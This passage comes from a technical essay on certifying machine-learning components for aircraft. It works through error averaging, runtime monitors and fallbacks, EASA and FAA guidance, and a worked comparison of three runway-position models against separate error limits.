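Numerical outputs have a similar limit. If the position error in each frame has standard deviation s, and the errors in any two frames have correlation ρ, the average over n frames has standard deviation

s × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ)

If the error from a single frame has a standard deviation of 50 metres, averaging 20 frames reduces it to 11 metres when the errors are independent. If the correlation between the errors in any two frames is 0.5, averaging 20 frames reduces it only to 36 metres, and no number of frames can bring it below 35 metres.

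How long a disturbance lasts could help a designer decide what to train the network for. Much of a camera's sensor noise changes randomly from frame to frame, so a tracker can suppress its effects. Haze, low sun and dirt on the lens last for many frames and don't average out. The designer could rely on the tracker to suppress the noise and train the network against the lasting disturbances. That might also avoid a problem measured by Yin and colleagues, who found that training a network against noise made it worse in fog. This approach would not work for noise with a fixed pattern, such as a faulty pixel.

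Tracking also takes time. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 120 metres per second each get 240 metres closer every second, or about 60 metres closer in the quarter of a second that five frames take. The tracker may need several seconds to get more independent views, because the intruder has to move in front of a different background. A tracker designed for straight flight will also lag when the intruder turns. The designer can make it respond faster, but it will then follow more of the network's errors.

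### Handing over to something else

When a monitor rejects an output, another function or the pilot has to take over. The right fallback depends on how long the gaps between accepted outputs last. Suppose a landing system gives one output per second for a minute and its monitor rejects 4.7% of outputs. If the rejections occurred at random, about 95% of approaches would have at least one, but nearly all the gaps would last only a second or two. The system could bridge them by calculating the aircraft's movement from its last accepted position. If the rejections were concentrated in a few approaches, most approaches would have none, but in those few the monitor might reject every output. The aircraft would then need to land using another system or divert to another airport.

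Rejections caused by fog would happen in clusters, and fog also limits what the pilot can see. Having the pilot take over in poor visibility is therefore a fallback with the same weakness as the camera. Abandoning the landing is safer because it doesn't require anyone to see the runway, but it uses fuel and takes time, and the aircraft eventually has to land somewhere.

The pilot also needs time to take over. ACAS X issues an advisory about once a second. In the concept of operations behind *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the pilot has to judge whether an advisory is safe before following it. This check may stop a turn towards a mountain, but a pilot can hardly work out within a second whether left was better than right. Unnecessary alerts make the task harder by adding to the pilot's workload, and TCAS II, the system that ACAS X will replace, already produces many of them.

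The designer can avoid some handovers by narrowing the operational design domain. Suppose a runway detector is wrong on 1% of images when visibility is at least five kilometres and on 12% when it is lower. If a tenth of all images come from the lower range, the average error is 2.1%. Restricting the system to visibility of at least five kilometres reduces the error to 1% without any change to the network. The designer could also replace the network with one trained only for clear air, which might be more accurate still. The restriction means that crews can't use the system for a tenth of the time, probably when they would value it most.

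A restriction works only if the aircraft can detect when it is about to leave the domain. Visibility reports may be out of date, and fog may cover only one end of a runway. A visibility limit also does not protect against an unfamiliar scene on a clear day, such as a runway with unusual markings.

A guarantee can also be almost useless if it covers only a narrow domain. HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, or about 118 knots, whereas the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. Damour and colleagues fixed the speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second, arguing that this is usually the worst case and that slower aircraft get similar advisories. A designer would have to prove that this is always true before relying on their safety net at other speeds.

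### When model and monitor share a weakness

The 0.2% rate of undetected errors in the earlier example depends on the monitor catching 90% of that model's errors. Adding a second monitor that also catches 90% would reduce undetected errors to 0.02% of inputs if the two monitors missed errors independently, but would leave the rate at 0.2% if they missed the same ones. The second monitor could still reject up to another 3% of correct outputs, so it might reduce availability without catching any more errors.

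Monitors are likely to miss the same errors if they use the same camera or were trained on the same data. Suppose someone refits an aircraft's runway camera and leaves it pointing 1° to one side. At three kilometres from the runway, the calculated position is then about 50 metres off to one side, but the monitors miss the error. An out-of-distribution detector accepts the images because they look ordinary. The network's uncertainty is low because it finds the runway corners precisely. The tracker's estimate is steady because the error is the same in every frame.

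A comparison with satellite navigation could reveal the error from a badly fitted camera, because satellite navigation doesn't depend on the camera. A radio altimeter could check the height that the system calculates from the image. But these checks have limits. If the satellite position can itself be off by 30 metres, the designer has to allow some disagreement to avoid constant false alarms. With an allowance of 100 metres, the check would miss the badly fitted camera and catch only larger errors.

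Retraining the network can also change how well the monitor works. A more robust network makes different errors from the original, and the monitor may detect a smaller share of them. The designer therefore has to retest the monitor on the new network's errors, separately for clear air, haze and every other important condition.

Measuring the monitor's detection rate takes more data when the network is more accurate, because there are fewer errors to detect. If the network is wrong on 2% of inputs, 10,000 labelled test images yield about 200 errors. If the monitor catches 180 of them, the designer can estimate its detection rate at 90%, plus or minus about four percentage points. If the network is wrong on only 0.2% of inputs, the same precision takes 100,000 images.

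## What certification asks for and how a designer justifies the balance

After choosing a network, a monitor and a fallback, a designer must convince a certification authority that the aircraft is safe with them on board. The authority expects a chain of evidence, not just test scores, that starts with the harm a wrong output could do and continues through the model's requirements, training and tests to the version that runs on the aircraft's computer.

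### Binding rules, guidance and drafts

Few of the documents that describe this chain for machine learning are binding. EASA's concept paper (Issue 2, March 2024) is guidance. EASA calls it "a first set of usable objectives" and warns that following it does not guarantee approval.

EASA can still make such objectives binding on a single project through a special condition, an extra requirement for cases that its existing rules don't cover. Its 2022 special condition for small aeroplanes, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems*, requires the applicant (the company seeking approval) to comply with every applicable objective in the concept paper's first issue.

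General rules are still at the proposal stage. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, with a three-month consultation, according to AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). EASA wrote it in response to the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says a second proposal will link the first proposal's general framework to existing aviation rules. When EASA (2026) described its work to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, it listed neither a second proposal nor a final decision on the first.

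EASA is also revising the concept paper. It released Proposed Issue 03 in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and systems that work with a remote human or with no human (EASA, 2026). It was still a proposal in September, so the objectives below come from Issue 2.

Industry is writing its own standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE, the European avionics standards body, opened a draft for comment in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That month, EUROCAE and SAE International were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026 (*ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). In October 2026, the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Even after publication, a company can rely on the standard only if the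 authority accepts it as a way to comply.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started by working on individual projects. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes how the FAA and each applicant agree on a method of compliance in an issue paper. Its example is a small network from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins submitted the network's design, operational design domain, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The FAA's 2024 AI roadmap sets out principles, including a preference for starting with low-criticality functions, and leaves broader standards for later.

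Even with an agreed method, a product still needs formal approval. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to formally approve the first machine-learning systems by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 overview covers guidance and research rather than individual products, so it doesn't show whether those approvals happened, or whether they included a system like Daedalean's for detecting other aircraft.

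### From a hazard to an error rate

Every aircraft system goes through a safety assessment. Engineers list the ways a function can fail and classify the effect of each failure on the aircraft and the people in it. Failures with worse effects have to be rarer. The classification also determines a development assurance level, from A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic to D for those with minor effects, which sets how much evidence the authority expects.

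For now, EASA does not accept learned components that contain items at level A or B. It also doesn't let the applicant lower the level of an item inside the learned component by pointing to protection elsewhere in the system. The whole system must pose no more risk than an equivalent conventional one.

Engineers do not usually give conventional software a failure probability. They rely on a disciplined development process to keep errors out, and calculate probabilities only for hardware and for the inputs that the software receives. A learned model is wrong on some inputs even if everyone followed the process perfectly, so EASA wants error rates to feed into the safety assessment. It outlines these steps:

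1. Define how the model can fail, and choose a measure for each failure that reflects the hazard.
2. Convert the measured performance into a conservative probability of failure, with a margin for the difference between test data and operation.
3. Work out how the rest of the system, such as a tracker, changes that probability.
4. Find the parts of the operational design domain where errors are concentrated, and restrict or redesign the system there if necessary.

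The first step rules out some popular scores. For example, a runway detector's mean average precision combines missed runways and false alarms into one number, although the two can have very different effects on an approach.

The third step can turn a single safety target into separate limits for the model. Suppose a camera system shows the crew an advisory position during the approach while they fly by other instruments. In this invented example, the safety assessment allows an undetected wrong position on at most 0.3% of approaches, whatever the weather. In clear conditions a monitor catches 70% of the wrong positions. In haze or low sun, which count as disturbed conditions, the procedure also requires the crew to compare the position with satellite navigation, and the two checks together catch 90%. The limit on the model's own error rate is

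permitted undetected rate / share of errors that the checks miss

which gives 0.3% / 0.3 = 1% in clear conditions and 0.3% / 0.1 = 3% in disturbed ones. The looser limit doesn't expose flights in haze to more risk, because the extra check makes up the difference.

The 3% limit depends heavily on the 90% detection rate. If the two checks catch only 85% of wrong positions in haze, the limit falls to 2%, and if they catch 80%, it falls to 1.5%. The designer therefore has to measure the detection rate in haze rather than assume that the crew or the monitor will do as well as in clear air.

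### What the trained model has to satisfy

Under objective LM-02 of Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper, the applicant chooses measures and acceptable levels for performance, bias, variance, stability and robustness as requirements on the training process. The perturbations in the stability requirement should represent the operational design domain. EASA leaves the levels to the applicant because they depend on the use, so Issue 2 doesn't specify how much clean accuracy an applicant may give up for a given gain in robust accuracy. The FAA's project-by-project method also leaves the balance to negotiation. A company that starts a project now has to check whether the final versions of NPA 2025-07 and Issue 03 set numerical limits.

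The applicant can choose only levels that fit the safety assessment. Setting them early also matters, because an applicant who has already seen the results can choose levels that a favourite model happens to meet.

#### Bias and variance

Bias is the systematic part of a model's error, and variance is the part that changes when engineers train the model again on different data. LM-07 has the applicant account for the trade-off between them when choosing a type of model. In the usual analysis,

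average squared error = bias² + variance + noise that no model can predict

Suppose the true stress in a manoeuvre is 100 MPa. When each model is retrained many times, a simple one predicts 94 MPa on average, with a standard deviation of 2 MPa, and a flexible one predicts 99 MPa on average, with a standard deviation of 8 MPa. The typical errors are 6.3 and 8.1 MPa, so the simple model is better. If ten times as much data cuts both variances to a tenth, the errors become 6.0 and 2.7 MPa, and the flexible model is better. EASA allows the applicant to choose a simpler model with higher bias as long as it meets the performance requirements, because simpler models are usually easier to train and explain.

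The bias-variance trade-off differs from the one between performance and robustness, because variance concerns changes to the training data and robustness concerns changes to the input of a trained model. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, every training run with enough data would produce a model that relies on the same weak features. Bias and variance would both be low, yet a small coordinated shift of the inputs would make the model fail almost every time. Good results for LM-07 therefore don't replace robustness tests.

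#### Stability of the training and of the model

LM-11 concerns the learning algorithm. Engineers replace some of the training data, add noise or wrong labels, or start from different random weights, and compare the resulting models. Suppose five training runs using the same method give error rates in disturbed conditions of 2.3%, 2.5%, 2.7%, 3.4% and 4.1%. The engineers may install the best network, because the aircraft will use only that one, with its weights fixed. But its lower error rate may be partly luck, so they need fresh data to measure its true error rate, and they can't count on getting 2.3% again the next time they retrain.

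LM-12 requires the applicant to verify the trained model's stability across the whole operational design domain. For performance, EASA asks for a weaker form of coverage, with test results on every pair of domain parameters. If a domain has eight parameters, each divided into five ranges, there are 700 pairs of ranges but 390,625 full combinations. A test set of a few thousand images can cover the pairs and still contain no image of a wet runway in low sun at a steep bank angle. A model can therefore meet the performance coverage requirement despite a weakness that appears only when three conditions coincide.

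#### Adverse conditions

LM-13 covers robustness in adverse conditions, including adversarial examples. EASA considers formal verification promising for this, but notes that current methods seem limited to local checks. It suggests that engineers use an exact solver to search for inputs on which the model fails, add them to the training data and retrain.

Retraining on failing inputs to improve robustness can lower clean accuracy, so the engineers have to measure performance again after every round. They may also need new test data. EASA warns that changing the data or the training after testing may invalidate the test set, because the engineers have used its results to shape the model.

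#### Generalisation bounds

Under LM-04 the applicant states how far the error rate in operation could exceed the one measured during development, and under LM-14 verifies this with the test data. EASA gives a classical bound that depends on the model's complexity:

gap < √[ (v × ln(2n/v) + ln(1/δ)) / n ]

where n is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and v, the VC dimension, measures how many different patterns the model type can fit. For a classifier with v = 7 and 100,000 examples, the bound at 95% confidence is 2.7 percentage points. For one with v = 77,000, which is also the number of adjustable numbers in Airbus's stress network, a million examples give a bound of 50 points, which is useless. Bringing it down to one point would take almost ten billion examples.

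A large independent test set avoids this problem because the bound then depends only on the number of tests. With 10,000 independent test examples, a standard inequality limits the gap to 1.2 points at the same confidence, whatever the size of the network. A bound this tight is useful for a component with an error limit of a few percent. It is valid only for inputs from the same distribution as the test set, so a bound from tests in clear air doesn't apply in fog.

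### The same properties after conversion

The tests described so far are run on the engineers' own computers. The applicant then converts the network for the aircraft and, under IMP-06, has to show that the conversion hasn't harmed its properties. IMP-09 repeats the stability verification on the converted network, and IMP-10 repeats the tests in adverse conditions. For IMP-10, EASA names edge cases, corner cases and out-of-distribution inputs but omits the adversarial examples it names for LM-13. A designer whose argument relies on adversarial tests still has good reason to repeat them on the converted network.

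Converting a trained network can leave its average performance unchanged and still break a stability guarantee. Let t be the largest difference between the outputs of the trained and converted networks at any input. If a permitted perturbation moves the trained network's output by at most s, it moves the converted network's output by at most s + 2t, because the two outputs may differ by up to t at both the original input and the perturbed one.

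Suppose engineers have proved that load errors of 5% move a predicted stress by at most 0.96, where the limit is 1. If conversion to fixed-point numbers changes each prediction by up to 0.03, the bound on the movement rises by twice that amount, to 1.02, because the movement is the difference between two predictions. The proof then no longer covers the installed network, even though the average prediction error would hardly change. The proof carries over only if conversion changes predictions by at most 0.02 throughout the region of the proof. Running the test set on both versions measures the change only at the test points, which helps explain why EASA expects applicants to need formal methods here.

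Some engineers also prune a network, which means removing its least important weights, or store the weights with fewer digits. If this changes the model's behaviour, EASA treats it as part of training, and the applicant has to verify the compressed model from the start. The choice of onboard computer can therefore affect the balance. A designer who knows the computer's limits early can train and compare networks that fit it, instead of discovering after verification that the robust one is too large.

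### Which kinds of evidence proved usable

EASA commissioned a two-year project, MLEAP, to find out how applicants could meet the hardest of these objectives. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) presents their conclusions rather than the agency's. The three organisations tried methods on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in pictures of aircraft, and reproducing the tables of ACAS Xu.

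The project found that generalisation bounds could be precise for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for deep ones, where some measures based on the size of the weights even pointed in the wrong direction. The team tried two remedies for the uneven training data in ACAS Xu. Neither clearly improved performance on new inputs, though the team thought they might help stability and robustness.

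EASA's MLEAP report compares three families of methods for assessing stability and robustness. Statistical methods measure results over many test inputs, formal methods prove properties, and empirical methods include field trials and expert judgement. The ratings below are the team's initial assessment of what each family could establish.

| Property | Statistical | Formal | Empirical |
|---|---|---|---|
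| Stability of the training algorithm | Suitable | Unsuitable | Unsuitable |
| Stability of the trained or installed model | Suitable | Suitable | Limited confidence |
| Bias and variance | Suitable | Poorly suited | Poorly suited |
| Robustness in corner cases | Suitable | Together with statistics | Only for specific scenarios |
| Whether the system can reach an unsafe state | Unsuitable | Suitable | Unsuitable |

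No single type of method covers every property, and the team recommends combining them. Statistical tests reach more of the domain than proofs do but can miss rare failures. A proof holds for every input in the region it covers, but that region is usually small. The team also asks what a score such as 95% accuracy means for an aircraft and how the errors in the other 5% of cases are distributed, which a single average doesn't show.

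### Choosing among three models

The advisory position system described earlier has limits of 1% in clear conditions and 3% in disturbed ones. Engineers could train three models for it. Model A has ordinary training, model B's training data includes a moderate share of disturbed images, and model C has strong robust training.

| | A | B | C | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong positions, clear | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 1% |
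| Wrong positions, disturbed | 9% | 2.5% | 1.9% | 3% |
| Undetected, clear | 0.09% | 0.24% | 0.48% | 0.3% |
| Undetected, disturbed | 0.9% | 0.25% | 0.19% | 0.3% |

Only B meets both limits. C is the most robust, but it is wrong too often on an ordinary clear day, and its good results in haze can't make up for that.

A choice based on average error could come out differently. If a share q of approaches takes place in disturbed conditions, the average error is

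A: 0.3% + 8.7% × q

B: 0.8% + 1.7% × q

The two averages are equal when q is 0.5 / 7, or about 7%. Below that, A has the lower average. If 5% of approaches are disturbed, A averages about 0.74% and B about 0.89%, so a designer who looked only at the average would install A. Crews who used it in haze would get an undetected wrong position on 0.9% of approaches, three times the permitted rate. This barely shows in the average because so few flights meet those conditions.

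The average also depends on where the aircraft flies. If an airline bases it at an airport where 30% of approaches are disturbed, A's average error rises to 2.9%, against 1.3% for B. The separate limits do not change with the route, as long as the mix of weather within each category stays the same.

"Disturbed" may be too broad a category. Suppose the disturbed test approaches are split equally between light haze, rain and low sun, and B is wrong on 0.5%, 1% and 6% of them. The average is still 2.5%, but B fails by a wide margin in low sun. The designer then needs a separate limit for each condition in which the average could hide such a weakness, or has to exclude low sun from the domain.

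A would be the best of the three if the operational design domain included only clear conditions and the aircraft could reliably recognise haze and switch the system off. Choosing B is therefore partly a decision to give crews the advisory position in haze.

A measured error rate of 0.8% does not yet show that the true rate is below 1%. If the engineers test B on 1,000 clear approaches and count 8 errors, the true rate could be as high as 1.4% at 95% confidence. With 25 errors on 1,000 disturbed approaches, the true rate could be as high as about 3.5%. If the measured rates stay the same, the engineers would need about 7,000 clear and 3,400 disturbed approaches to show that B meets its limits. These approaches must be independent, so successive images from one approach don't count separately. A model with more room below its limits would need fewer tests, which is another reason not to choose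 one that only just passes.

To justify B, the designer records:

- the hazard classification, the 0.3% target, and the calculation of the two limits, with the measurements behind the 70% and 90% detection rates
- the operational design domain, the boundary between clear and disturbed conditions, and the flight data that support both
- the results of A and C on the same validation data, and the reasons for rejecting them, including the option of restricting A to clear air
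- the training recipe, the share of disturbed images, the results with slightly more and slightly fewer of them, and the spread over repeated training runs
- the number of errors and tests in each condition and for each pair of domain parameters, with confidence limits
- the share of test points at which a verifier proved stability, found a violation or reached no answer, for a stated ε and tolerance
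- the differences between the trained and the installed network, and the tests repeated on the aircraft's computer
- the monitor's detection rate on B's own errors
- the data that the aircraft will record in service, and the thresholds at which the designer will investigate.

The last item follows from two further objectives, SA-02 and SA-03, in which EASA asks the applicant to check in service that the design assumptions still hold. For B, the designer might set a threshold on how often the camera and satellite positions disagree in haze. If they start to disagree more often, the weather, the camera or the runways may no longer resemble those in the test data.

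### Can such evidence support very low failure rates?

B's limits are a few percent because the example is an advisory function whose failure has minor consequences. For more serious failures, critics can object that no realistic test set or collection of local proofs comes close to what the safety assessment requires. The arithmetic supports this objection, because passing n independent trials without a failure shows only that a system's true failure rate is below about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The table applies this bound to the usual limits for large aeroplanes and to a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

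| Effect of the failure | Usual limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major (level C) | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1 year |
| Hazardous (level B) | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 100 years |
| Catastrophic (level A) | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

Local proofs don't show that a model meets the required failure rates, because they cover only small boxes around the test points and leave most of a large input space unchecked. Generalisation bounds don't show it either, because they limit an average error and are far too loose for such low rates. EASA concedes that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs further research.

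One reply is that nobody demonstrates 10⁻⁹ by testing conventional software either. Authorities accept such software because of how engineers specified, wrote and checked it, and EASA designed learning assurance to give comparable confidence in training. The comparison is helpful but limited, because engineers can trace conventional code to requirements and check that their tests have exercised every part of it. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single input can exercise all of a neural network, so full test coverage shows almost nothing. Because engineers can learn less from inspecting the network's design, the case for certification has to rely more on data.

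A second reply is that the model does not have to meet the target alone. Suppose an aircraft makes one approach per flight hour, the model is wrong on 1% of approaches, and a monitor catches 90% of its errors. To reach 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, another independent check has to stop 99% of the remaining errors, which a comparison with another navigation system might do. To reach 10⁻⁷, the check has to stop 99.99%. At that level, nearly all the safety comes from the check, and a more accurate or more robust model mainly reduces the number of rejected outputs. The calculation assumes that the failures are independent, and EASA warns applicants to verify that redundant parts don't make the same errors.

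The objection applies differently to some components. A collision-avoidance network has so few inputs that a verifier can cover its whole input domain, and EASA's MLEAP report recognises such low-dimensional cases as exceptions to the rule that proofs hold only around particular inputs. Even then, the requirements may be wrong or the sensors may measure the encounter incorrectly.

The authorities have in effect accepted the objection for the most critical functions. EASA excludes levels A and B for now, and the FAA began with a level D advisory function. Level C is the difficult case, because EASA's guidance allows it but ordinary development data fall well short of 300,000 hours. A designer at level C therefore needs independent checks as well as a well-tested model.

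An airline could collect some of the missing hours in service by running the network in the background, where it has no effect on the flight, and later comparing its outputs with a trusted reference. A year without a failure in the fleet above would support a failure rate of about 10⁻⁵, but only for the conditions the fleet met. A few hundred hours in fog, for example, would provide little evidence of how reliable the network is in fog. If the designer then retrains the network to make it more robust, the count starts again, because the earlier hours were recorded with the old network.
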